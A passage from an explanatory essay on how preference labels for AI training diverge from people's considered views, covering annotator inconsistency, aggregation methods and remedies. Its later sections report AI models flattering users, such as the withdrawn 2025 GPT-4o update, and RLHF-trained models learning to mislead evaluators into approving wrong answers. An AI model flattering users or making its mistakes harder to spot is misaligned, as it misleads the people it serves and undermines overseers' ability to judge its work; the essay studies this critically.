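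None of these experiments tests that prediction properly. A better test would ask people in advance for their principles about kidney patients, show them where their choices conflict, vary the order of the arguments, and repeat the questions some months later.

The experiments with gambles come closest to this design, but their participants were choosing for themselves, whereas an annotator usually judges an answer for someone else. She might correct a contradiction in her own investments within seconds and still have no principle for weighing a stranger's hopes for a bakery against the risk that rent will use up the profits.

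## What do the preference labels used to train AI record?

The annotator who compares two replies about the bakery can read both in full but has to imagine how much the woman who asked has saved, whether she has already decided, and how she takes bad news.

This label is a hypothetical choice if the annotator is told to pick the reply she would rather receive. Other instructions make her predict someone else's choice. The outside annotators in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), for example, had to assess conversations as if they were the users. A company can also give annotators a rubric that ranks accuracy above warmth. Their labels then record the company's priorities, so a correct label may conflict with the annotator's own priorities.

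*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes external rubrics as common in collecting "preference" data. For its own dataset, researchers told 3,603 annotators in five countries to rely only on their own opinions. Both kinds of label look the same in a training file, because each records only that one response was chosen over another.

Judging on a stranger's behalf is hard. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own labels. In a typical post, outsiders demographically similar to the writer found all the broad emotions the writer had reported, while other outsiders found half of them.

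Some researchers avoid this difficulty by having people judge answers to their own questions. The best-known example is the PRISM dataset (Kirk et al., 2024). *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses ratings from 1,396 of its participants, who typically held six conversations each. Some conversations were about the participant's values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. But the participants were paid to chat, and many may have had no use for the answers.

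*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to real needs by having 87 people choose between answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. On pairs where users had a clear preference, a language model judge matched their choice only 59.6% of the time, even with access to personal information about them.

### How often do annotators contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored similar material differently. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Software measured how similar two prompts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The threshold for counting a pair as similar was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in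 PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Neither figure is an error rate. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but only 65 pairs had identical answers too. In most of the others, people had given different scores to different answers, as raters are expected to do. All the PluriHarms pairs came from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those the researchers themselves thought one request was more harmful than the other.

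At the same threshold, a robustness check in the same paper finds that 24,138 of 43,933 PRISM pairs (54.9%) are inconsistent. This result is very different, probably because the check compares rival answers to the same message. Chen and colleagues' counts imply that PRISM has about 41,000 such pairs. If so, the claim that a typical PRISM participant contradicts herself on more than half of similar pairs is mostly evidence that people like some answers better than others.

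Better evidence comes from 44 pairs in which one person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these pairs by the most likely cause:

| Classification | Pairs | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
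| Measurement artefact, such as misreading the task | 4 | An answer that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

It's hard to think of a preference about greetings that would explain scores of 10, 50 and 100. But a reader can reasonably find the neutral answer about West balanced one day and evasive the next.

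These 44 pairs don't show how often people contradict themselves, since the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and don't report how many identical answers received similar scores. A single greeting scored three times can also account for three of the 44 pairs. The researchers classified the pairs using their own judgement, including about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes.

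Some of those scores may have other causes. PRISM participants often saw several answers together, so the same plain greeting might score 100 beside clumsy ones and 50 beside a warmer one. A score of 10 is harder to explain by comparison with other answers, but the participant may have been bored or careless. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, though people can pass a check and then stop paying attention.

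Only four of the 44 pairs were about ethical or political questions, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. The most striking contradictions are therefore about pleasantries, where little depends on the score, and are weak evidence that annotators have no preferences about honesty or harm.

### Wording and order

Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs contain what the researchers considered the same request in different words. Annotators scored the two versions more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels and suppress the automatic shutdown.

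| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Disabling a reactor's protections | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

With the app, people's scores varied but the average hardly moved, as one would expect from random error. With the reactor, the wording shifted the average by 15 points, and adding annotators would not remove that gap. But one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and an engineer might see a real difference between the two reactor requests.

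The order of the options can also influence people without their knowing it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people judge four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

AI developers can largely cancel out the effect of answer position by randomising which answer appears on which side. Suppose 60% of annotators would choose A on its merits, but one annotator in ten always picks the answer on the left. A would get 64% if it were always on the left and 54% if it were always on the right. With random positions it gets 59%, close to the true 60%.

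Randomising the order doesn't correct for any effect of the instructions' wording if every annotator reads the same ones. Wu also cites a 2025 study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in which simple changes to wording or display shifted annotators' preferences.

### Who counts as an inconsistent annotator?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the majority verdict. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They divided that variation by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's scores. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict the annotator's score.

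The half of annotators with the lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts when a score of 50 is the cutoff between harmless and harmful. They conclude that inconsistency biases verdicts towards leniency.

However, this ratio treats any difference between scores within a theme as inconsistency, even when the requests deserve different scores. Someone who gives 5 to a question about where a chief executive went to college and 80 to one about schoolchildren's personal details is being discerning, but her ratio rises if both count as privacy. An annotator who treats anything involving privacy as dangerous would have a lower ratio and a higher average score. The link between consistency and severity may therefore come partly from how the researchers defined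 consistency.

The 18.6% figure also looks too high. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so removing the less consistent half flipped about 11% of verdicts. The published figure seems to come from adding the 17 and the 11. Some of those flips would probably happen with any change of panel, because a small change in the ratings can flip a verdict close to 50.

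Companies would find it hard to screen out such annotators in advance. In a model based on 97 annotators, age, education, politics, psychological traits and similar characteristics explained almost none of the differences in this ratio.

### Scores and choices

The evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms comes from scores, but developers often train reward models on choices between two answers. A person's scores can change without changing her choice. The annotator who gave 87 and then 54 to the neutral answer about West would have chosen it both times over a rival answer that she scored 40 each time.

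People also use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetics by scoring items from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two items. One annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators agreed more closely when they chose between two items.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how such habits can mislead researchers. Three people rated emotional content from eight AI systems. Their scores had weak positive correlations of 0.17 to 0.18, but their average scores differed, at 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Their agreement was only 0.014 on a measure that takes these differences into account, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They also differed so much over which systems they favoured that researchers could not identify a winner from the ratings.

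Choices avoid the problem of scales, but they aren't necessarily stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared answers to their own questions, then compared the same answers again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. This happens to match the rate the kidney studies imply for their hardest pairs. People could also say the answers were about the same, so some of the other 24 may have been ties rather than reversals.

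People preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, this difference could be due to chance, but we would expect it if people waver most on close choices.

People's general wishes for how an AI should behave seem much steadier than their choices between particular answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 returning PRISM participants the wishes they had written down about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences. But people can easily agree with a general statement, especially one they are told is theirs. This result is also hard to compare with ten people's choices between particular answers, since a person can want honest advice for years and still waver over which of two replies is more honest.

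### Why annotators disagree with one another

Many pairs get only one label, so it matters whether another annotator would have chosen differently. Three recent studies had three people label each pair. Annotators in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) followed a set procedure with four criteria. Those in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) were experts who compared research reports, and those in *SocialArena* (2026) gave their preferences about social situations.

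| Task | All three agreed | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison on four set criteria | 70% | 6% |
| Research reports | 58% | 25% |
| Social situations | 39% | 6% |

The studies used different numbers of options, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But within the study of research reports, agreement was higher on law and science than on daily life and the arts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts.

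People often disagree with the preference labels in HH-RLHF, a training dataset Anthropic released in 2022. Anthropic reported that researchers agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time. Wu's 50 participants matched the existing labels in only 56.1% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

People may disagree because they chose carelessly, because their considered views differ, or because they understand the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. An annotator who takes it to mean supportive will pick the warm reply about the bakery, and one who takes it to mean informative will pick the warning, even though they might agree about which reply the woman should get. Each could give the same answer every month, so asking them again would not reveal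 that they understood the instructions differently.

*TaP* (2025) reports that AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for human annotators. But judges can agree because they share a bias, such as favouring the longer answer, so high agreement doesn't show that people would endorse a label.

### Length, confidence and flattery

Chen and colleagues measured which features of an answer PRISM participants favored when they compared answers to the same message, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher, the strongest association they found. Scores were 3.7 points higher for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 points higher for lists and headings. They were 2.1 points lower for refusals and disclaimers about being an AI, while cautionary phrases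 made almost no difference.

A preference for longer answers may be reasonable, since they often contain more of what people want. Chen and colleagues found that at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers in their written comments, while 7% asked for shorter ones. People who asked for shorter answers also gave less weight to length when scoring other conversations. For these people, the scores partly reflect a preference they know they have and are willing to state.

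The more worrying possibility is that people mistake length for quality. Participants saw longer answers as more factual, but Chen and colleagues didn't check whether those answers were. They also review similar findings from 2024. Hosking and colleagues reported that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, and Sharma and colleagues found a preference for answers that agree with the user. An annotator who learned that confident phrasing had persuaded her to choose a false answer would presumably want to change her label.

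PRISM participants had also said beforehand how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and safety. Chen and colleagues tested whether these priorities predicted the scores participants gave. On average, the priorities didn't predict how much weight people gave to text features meant to represent those qualities, such as the density of names and numbers for factuality. But people who said they cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that other participants saw as strong in it.

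The effect was small. A model one standard deviation stronger in a quality gained about 0.9 extra points out of 100 from someone whose priority for that quality was one standard deviation higher. Still, the scores contain some information about what people say they value, although length affects them more.

### Did values decide the choice?

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested whether people's preferences reveal their values, using 775 PRISM conversations about values or controversial topics from 200 participants. A language model read each participant's written feedback and listed the reasons given for preferring some answers to others. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the person's values or cultural perspective, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% factuality and 17.4% fluency.

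Yao and colleagues sorted the pairs of answers into four equal groups, from the smallest difference in values to the largest. The share of feedback mentioning values rose from 5.7% in the first group to 15.5% in the second, then fell to 13.9% in the third and 10.4% in the fourth, even though the answers in those last two groups differed more in values.

But people can choose an answer because of their values without saying so. PRISM feedback was typically about 25 words long, and someone who approves of an answer's politics may just call it helpful. When asked directly how important different reasons had been for choosing an answer, participants rated "values" 67 out of 100 on average across all types of conversation, compared with 82.6 for both helpfulness and fluency. However, a direct question can prompt people to cite a reason they hadn't considered when choosing.

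Neither figure measures what caused the choice. Together they suggest that values matter to many people, who weigh them against other qualities. If someone picks between a well-written answer she disagrees with and a clumsy one she agrees with, a developer can't tell from her pick which she would have chosen if both had been well written.

### Explaining the answer they rejected

Wu ran a choice-blindness test with 50 people doing a standard annotation task. Each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and had to explain half of their choices. For four pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants explicitly reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

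People may have noticed the swap in some of the other 91% of cases. In 34.5% of the 200 cases, their reasons matched the answer they had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. In another 35.5%, their reasons were too vague to match either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". In 21%, their reasons came from the answer they had rejected. Nine people reported no swaps during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed it and assumed that the website had made a mistake. AI models initially coded the reasons, which adds some uncertainty to these figures.

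The experiment also made swaps harder to notice than they would be on many annotation platforms, because the second page showed only one answer, with no indication of whether it had been A or B.

Wu argues that people who notice a swap but don't object still corrupt the training data. That would be true if platforms swapped people's answers, but they normally don't. The training file contains the original choice, and failing to notice a later swap doesn't make that choice wrong. Like the Swedish survey with reversed moral statements, though, the swap experiment shows that people's reasons are a poor check on their choices.

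### Where one answer is plainly better

Annotators' labels still have value. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that stable preferences probably support many labels, particularly when the answers clearly differ in quality. For example, almost anyone would say that an answer that only repeats the user's question is worse than one that addresses it, and more reflection is unlikely to change their minds.

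People can agree closely about the quality of AI answers. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. Occasional mistakes matter little in clear cases, because they are mostly random and a majority vote can correct them. If each annotator picks the better answer 90% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three will be right about 97% of the time.

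But annotators have to be able to tell which answer is better. One question in Wu's experiment was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer that mentioned Venus, then saw the swapped answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". When annotators can't check the facts, a fluent mistake can look clearly better, and they may choose it confidently.

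Developers can improve the data by keeping only strong preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its model only on "much better" choices, which made up 291 of its 821 usable judgements. This filter would discard an annotator's slight preference for the warm reply about the bakery, along with many other close choices between kindness and candour.

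## What does a model learn when labels and considered views diverge?

Suppose developers keep close calls like the bakery replies in their data. On reflection, 40% of annotators would favour the warm Reply A, and 60% would favour Reply B, which warns about the rent. What a model learns from the labels depends on the kind of mistakes the annotators make.

If 40% of annotators would favour reply A on reflection and 60% would favour reply B, B leads by 20 points. If every label then has a 20% chance of being wrong, whichever reply the annotator would favour, A gets 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 44% of the labels. B still wins, but its lead shrinks to 12 points. If instead A's warmth leads 30% of those who would favour B on reflection to choose A, while only 5% of those who would favour A choose B, A wins with 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 56% of the labels.

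When errors are random, adding labels makes the majority more likely to pick the right answer, B. It picks B about two times in three with 11 labels, 89% of the time with 101, and almost always with 1,001. When errors are one-sided, the majority picks A at these same rates, so adding labels makes it more likely to be wrong.

Random errors can still distort what a model learns if they are more common on some questions than on others. Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer the more tactful of two otherwise equal replies, and 70% would prefer the better laid-out one. If they mislabel 20% of the tact comparisons and 2% of the layout comparisons, the shares in the data become 62% and 69%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, tact is then worth 0.49 points and layout 0.81. If the points simply add up, a tidy, tactless reply will outscore a tactful, untidy one, although people care equally about both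 qualities.

### How training widens a small lead

When developers train the language model on the reward model's scores, a narrow lead for one kind of reply can grow until the model gives that kind almost every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the usual method, which pushes the model towards high scores but penalises it for straying from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how hard the training pushes, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

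If the original model gave Replies A and B equally often, the bakery labels would have these effects:

| β | Share of A if labels match considered views | With random error | With one-sided error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 44% | 56% |
| 5 | 12% | 23% | 77% |
| 10 | 2% | 8% | 92% |

With strong training, random error does little harm, since the model still gives the better reply 92% of the time. One-sided error is much more harmful, because if it leads a narrow majority of labels to favor the worse reply, the model will give that reply nearly every time.

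Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. With light training, sycophancy increases if replies that agree with such beliefs score higher on average than replies that correct them. With heavier training, the average predicts this less reliably, because a few agreeing replies with very high scores can outweigh the rest. In their computational experiments, gaps in scores were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

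One proposal is to penalize agreement just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. Developers can check which beliefs are false on questions of fact, but nobody can check in advance whether a user's planned bakery will fail. Penalizing agreement about such plans might therefore discourage deserved encouragement as well as flattery.

### One set of labels, many explanations

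A developer cannot tell from the share of labels favouring A how many people would favour it on reflection. If 60% favoured A on reflection and a fifth of all labels were wrong at random, 56% of labels would favour A. The same 56% could also arise if only 40% favoured A on reflection and the errors leaned towards A. In that case, a developer who corrected for random error would raise the estimate from 56% to 60%, moving it further from the true figure.

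In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into choices and includes all her biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An annotator who keeps picking warm replies may value warmth and choose well. She may instead value candour and be fooled by warm prose. She may even detest warmth and always choose the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations can predict every label she will ever give, so collecting more labels can't rule any of them out.

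Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't identify a person's wants and biases by taking the simplest account that fits her behaviour, though scientists often choose this way between theories that fit equally well. If one account fits, reversing both the wants and the biases gives another that fits equally well and is almost as simple. Some absurd accounts are probably simpler than the sensible one. An account in which she wants to do exactly what she does is very short, whereas a realistic one has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

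The solution is to make what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well. People rely on these all the time when they judge one another, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". One modest assumption would be that people don't want to choose an answer because of a false belief about what it contains. But these assumptions can't be inferred from the choices alone. Asking the annotator which picks were mistakes doesn't avoid the problem, because her reply is more behaviour to interpret and can depend on the order of the questions. Treating her considered view as better evidence than her first pick is itself a normative assumption, though one that most people would accept.

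### What the training file leaves out

Reward models usually receive the prompt and the replies but no information about who chose between them, what mood that person was in or how they understood the instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such unrecorded influences hidden context. They prove that, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of votes an option wins against the others.

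The ranking of two replies can depend on what else the developers included in the data, even when nobody makes a mistake. For example, a third reply about the bakery, C, might scold the user for her foolishness. If 60% of annotators rank the replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, most people prefer A to B. But A wins 60% of the votes against each rival, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest. Without C in the data, it would have scored A highest.

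The method also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of value from reading about it and 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grant gains users 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels are against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the hidden influences have the same random spread for every option, the trained ranking matches the ranking by average value. In general, though, no method can recover that average from comparisons alone.

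Developers sometimes create hidden context themselves. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on both.

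As a partial remedy, they trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This cut the 25.1% to 13.4% in the best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that something unrecorded is making the labels disagree, but they can't tell from it whether the cause is a real difference in values or a mistake. A mistake that nearly everyone makes would also leave the range narrow.

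### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

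Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

These users were rating answers to their own questions, so their ratings were closer to real choices than most annotators' labels are. Their stake in the answers evidently didn't protect them from flattery. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. The main signal had been limiting sycophancy, so feedback doesn't always encourage it.

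OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users grow tired of flattery, but flattery would still satisfy users who learn to want it.

### Approval that rests on a mistake

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattery affects the people who receive it. In two of their three experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined being in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that responded in one of these two ways.

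People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return to whoever had given them. In the real conflicts, people whose chatbot took their side felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. These effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

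Whether flattery served these people worse depends on whether they should have apologised. Online readers had already decided this for the imagined disputes, but nobody judged the real ones, and some of those participants may have been right to stand firm. The study also had no neutral reply, so the difference in ratings may come as much from disliking criticism as from liking praise. Nobody asked participants a month later what they thought of the advice. The best evidence that they would withdraw their approval is that many called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only echoing them, so they approved of it partly because they were wrong about what it was doing.

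Questions with right answers provide a cleaner test, because someone who wants a correct answer would not endorse a wrong one after learning the truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF raised evaluators' approval by 9.4% and 6.0% in two versions of a question-answering task and by 14.3% in programming, but barely made the answers more correct. Evaluators also accepted more wrong answers and, in question answering, more often did so with complete confidence. A model trained on a better reward misled them much less often, which suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem.

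This finding suggests that the worked example is too optimistic. The example assumed that a fixed 30% of the people who would favour B on reflection tick A. But training reinforces whatever raises approval, including whatever makes mistakes harder to spot. Annotators who could recognise the original model's weak answers may not recognise the trained model's, so the share of one-sided errors can grow if developers keep collecting labels on new outputs.

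*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is built into training on preferences, because asking "which is better?" reduces a complicated judgement to one choice, and that choice still reflects agreement with the user. It concludes that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. This is right about collecting more of the same labels, but too strong as a general claim. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, whether training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on what annotators reward. If annotators reliably preferred corrections to agreement, the same training would make the model less sycophantic.

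### Should preferences be the target at all?

The problem discussed so far is that labels don't accurately record what people would prefer on reflection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment even when they are recorded accurately.

A preference label records which of two replies an annotator chose, but not why. An annotator may pick the warm reply about the bakery because the user hadn't asked for criticism, or because she likes the tone. The label is the same in both cases, but if the next user asks for frank criticism, the first reason favours a warning and the second still favours warmth. A model trained only on the ranking could generalise either way.

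A single score also assumes that people can always trade their values off against one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a rich country without political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equal. Preferences change too, and when addiction or pressure changes them, it is unclear which ones an AI should satisfy.

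They propose that an AI should meet the standards of its role, which for a chatbot means being a good assistant. A good assistant would respect the baker's values, admit that it doesn't know how much risk she can bear, and help her make her own informed choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that labels already work somewhat like this. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators judged how well an output followed instructions, rather than what they wanted for themselves. On this view, a label is evidence about what good assistance looks like, so a company can overrule an annotator who was misled by confident prose without claiming to know her deepest wishes.

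Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that preferences mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or only doing what others expect. Economists have suggested correcting for such influences, for example by ignoring choices made under addiction, but this requires an outside standard for what counts as a distortion. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same gap. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use structured descriptions of values that include people's reasons, though they describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical".

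These are good arguments against treating a label as final, but researchers still need to measure what people think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society should decide together what a good assistant does. Researchers would then have to ask people about assistants in imagined situations, and the answers could again depend on wording, order and mood. This is a better question to ask, but people's first answers to it may still differ from their considered views.

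### What can be said for the labels

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a score from preferences can work well for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. In these tasks, people usually know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort.

Labels are also fairly reliable when one reply is much better. In the worked example, A overtook B once more than 20% of B's supporters ticked A. If 90% of people favoured B on reflection, more than 45% of them would have to tick A before it overtook B. Ghafouri and colleagues' point that clear differences in quality probably produce valid labels therefore holds even when one-sided errors are quite large, but it fails when a fluent mistake looks better than a correct answer.

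For closer cases, developers could use a better model of people's errors. If they knew the error rates in the worked example, they could write the true share favouring A as p, solve 0.95p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.56, and recover the correct 40%. But if they thought only 10% of B's supporters ticked A, they would get 54% and wrongly train the model to favour A. Developers can't tell from the labels which rate is right, so they would need other evidence, such as what a sample of annotators say after reflection.

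Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest narrowing the possibilities by modelling errors as the result of people sensibly rationing their limited time and attention. Such a model would give more weight to choices made after longer thought. That is reasonable when haste causes the errors, but in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. A long response time can reflect careful thought or just a hard choice, and an error model would have to separate the two.

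Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind, developers can defensibly train on those answers as a weak preference for A. They object to treating non-attitudes, or answers that follow the wording or order of the options, the same way.

It is less clear that removing such answers would produce a better chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues left out inconsistent annotators and compared the labels, not models trained on them. A direct test would be to train one model on all the labels and another on the filtered ones, then give people the relevant facts and plenty of time to judge both models' replies.

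## Can preference data be collected so that they come closer to considered views?

Developers can change how they collect preference labels instead of filtering out bad ones afterwards. Proposals range from adding a button to the form to having a long conversation with annotators about their values. All of them take more time than a quick "A or B?", so they are worthwhile only if they produce answers that people are more likely to stand by.

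### Asking more than "A or B?"

The easiest change is to add a "no preference" button. In McElfresh and colleagues' kidney survey, people left the decision to a coin 30% of the time when given the option, so annotators would probably use such a button often. But some would press it to finish sooner, and others because they felt torn. Two buttons, "about the same" and "I can't decide", would at least let people say whether they were indifferent or torn.

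Developers can also repeat some pairs without telling annotators. Suppose each annotator sees 20 pairs twice. Someone who answers at random will match her earlier answer on about ten of them, while someone who departs from her usual answer 6% of the time will match on about 18. That difference is large enough to identify most people who click at random. Repeating pairs won't identify an annotator who consistently prefers flattery, because she may match on all 20.

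Certainty ratings have a similar weakness. They help when annotators know that they are guessing, but not when a fluent mistake has convinced them.

Asking for reasons can help more, because a developer who sees a bad reason can discount the label. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers collected reasons from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four chatbot answers to each of up to 20 invented questions. They then rated six features that an answer might have, from −10 for "avoid this" to 10 for "do this", and could add features of their own. In one question, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead asked for a legal way to avoid hiring them. Participants wanted the answer to warn the manager about the penalties for discrimination, and on average they didn't want it to help the manager avoid hiring women, even legally.

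The researchers used these ratings to score new answers to 140 of the questions, and 982 people then ranked those answers. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, putting about three-quarters of pairs in the right order. Chance would give 50% on both measures. The first figure is low partly because people disagree, so no single score could predict everyone's choices.

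Participants rated the features after ranking the answers, so they may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. The choice-blindness experiments show how easily people do this. Asking about features before showing any answers would reduce the problem, though people might then overlook features they would notice only in a real answer.

### Talking the choice through first

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had people discuss their judgements with a chatbot, which then built a reward model for each person. In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully. The procedure had five steps.

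1. The person sees a few contrasting examples and says whether each is respectful, and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others.
3. The person says which of these matter. Anyone whose view has changed can go back over the examples.
4. The system asks about the new example it is least sure of, such as one it considers 51% likely to be respectful.
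5. The whole conversation becomes the instructions for a language model that judges new cases on the person's behalf.

Participants then labelled 50 cases, and Blair and colleagues tested how well each personal reward model predicted labels not used to build it. Accuracy was 68%, compared with 59% for a version that used people's examples and explanations but left out the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people judged accidents from the Moral Machine, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it.

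Participants meant different things by "respectful". One considered only whether the character stayed in its own quarter of the field, while three others used seven features each. Only two participants used the same set of features.

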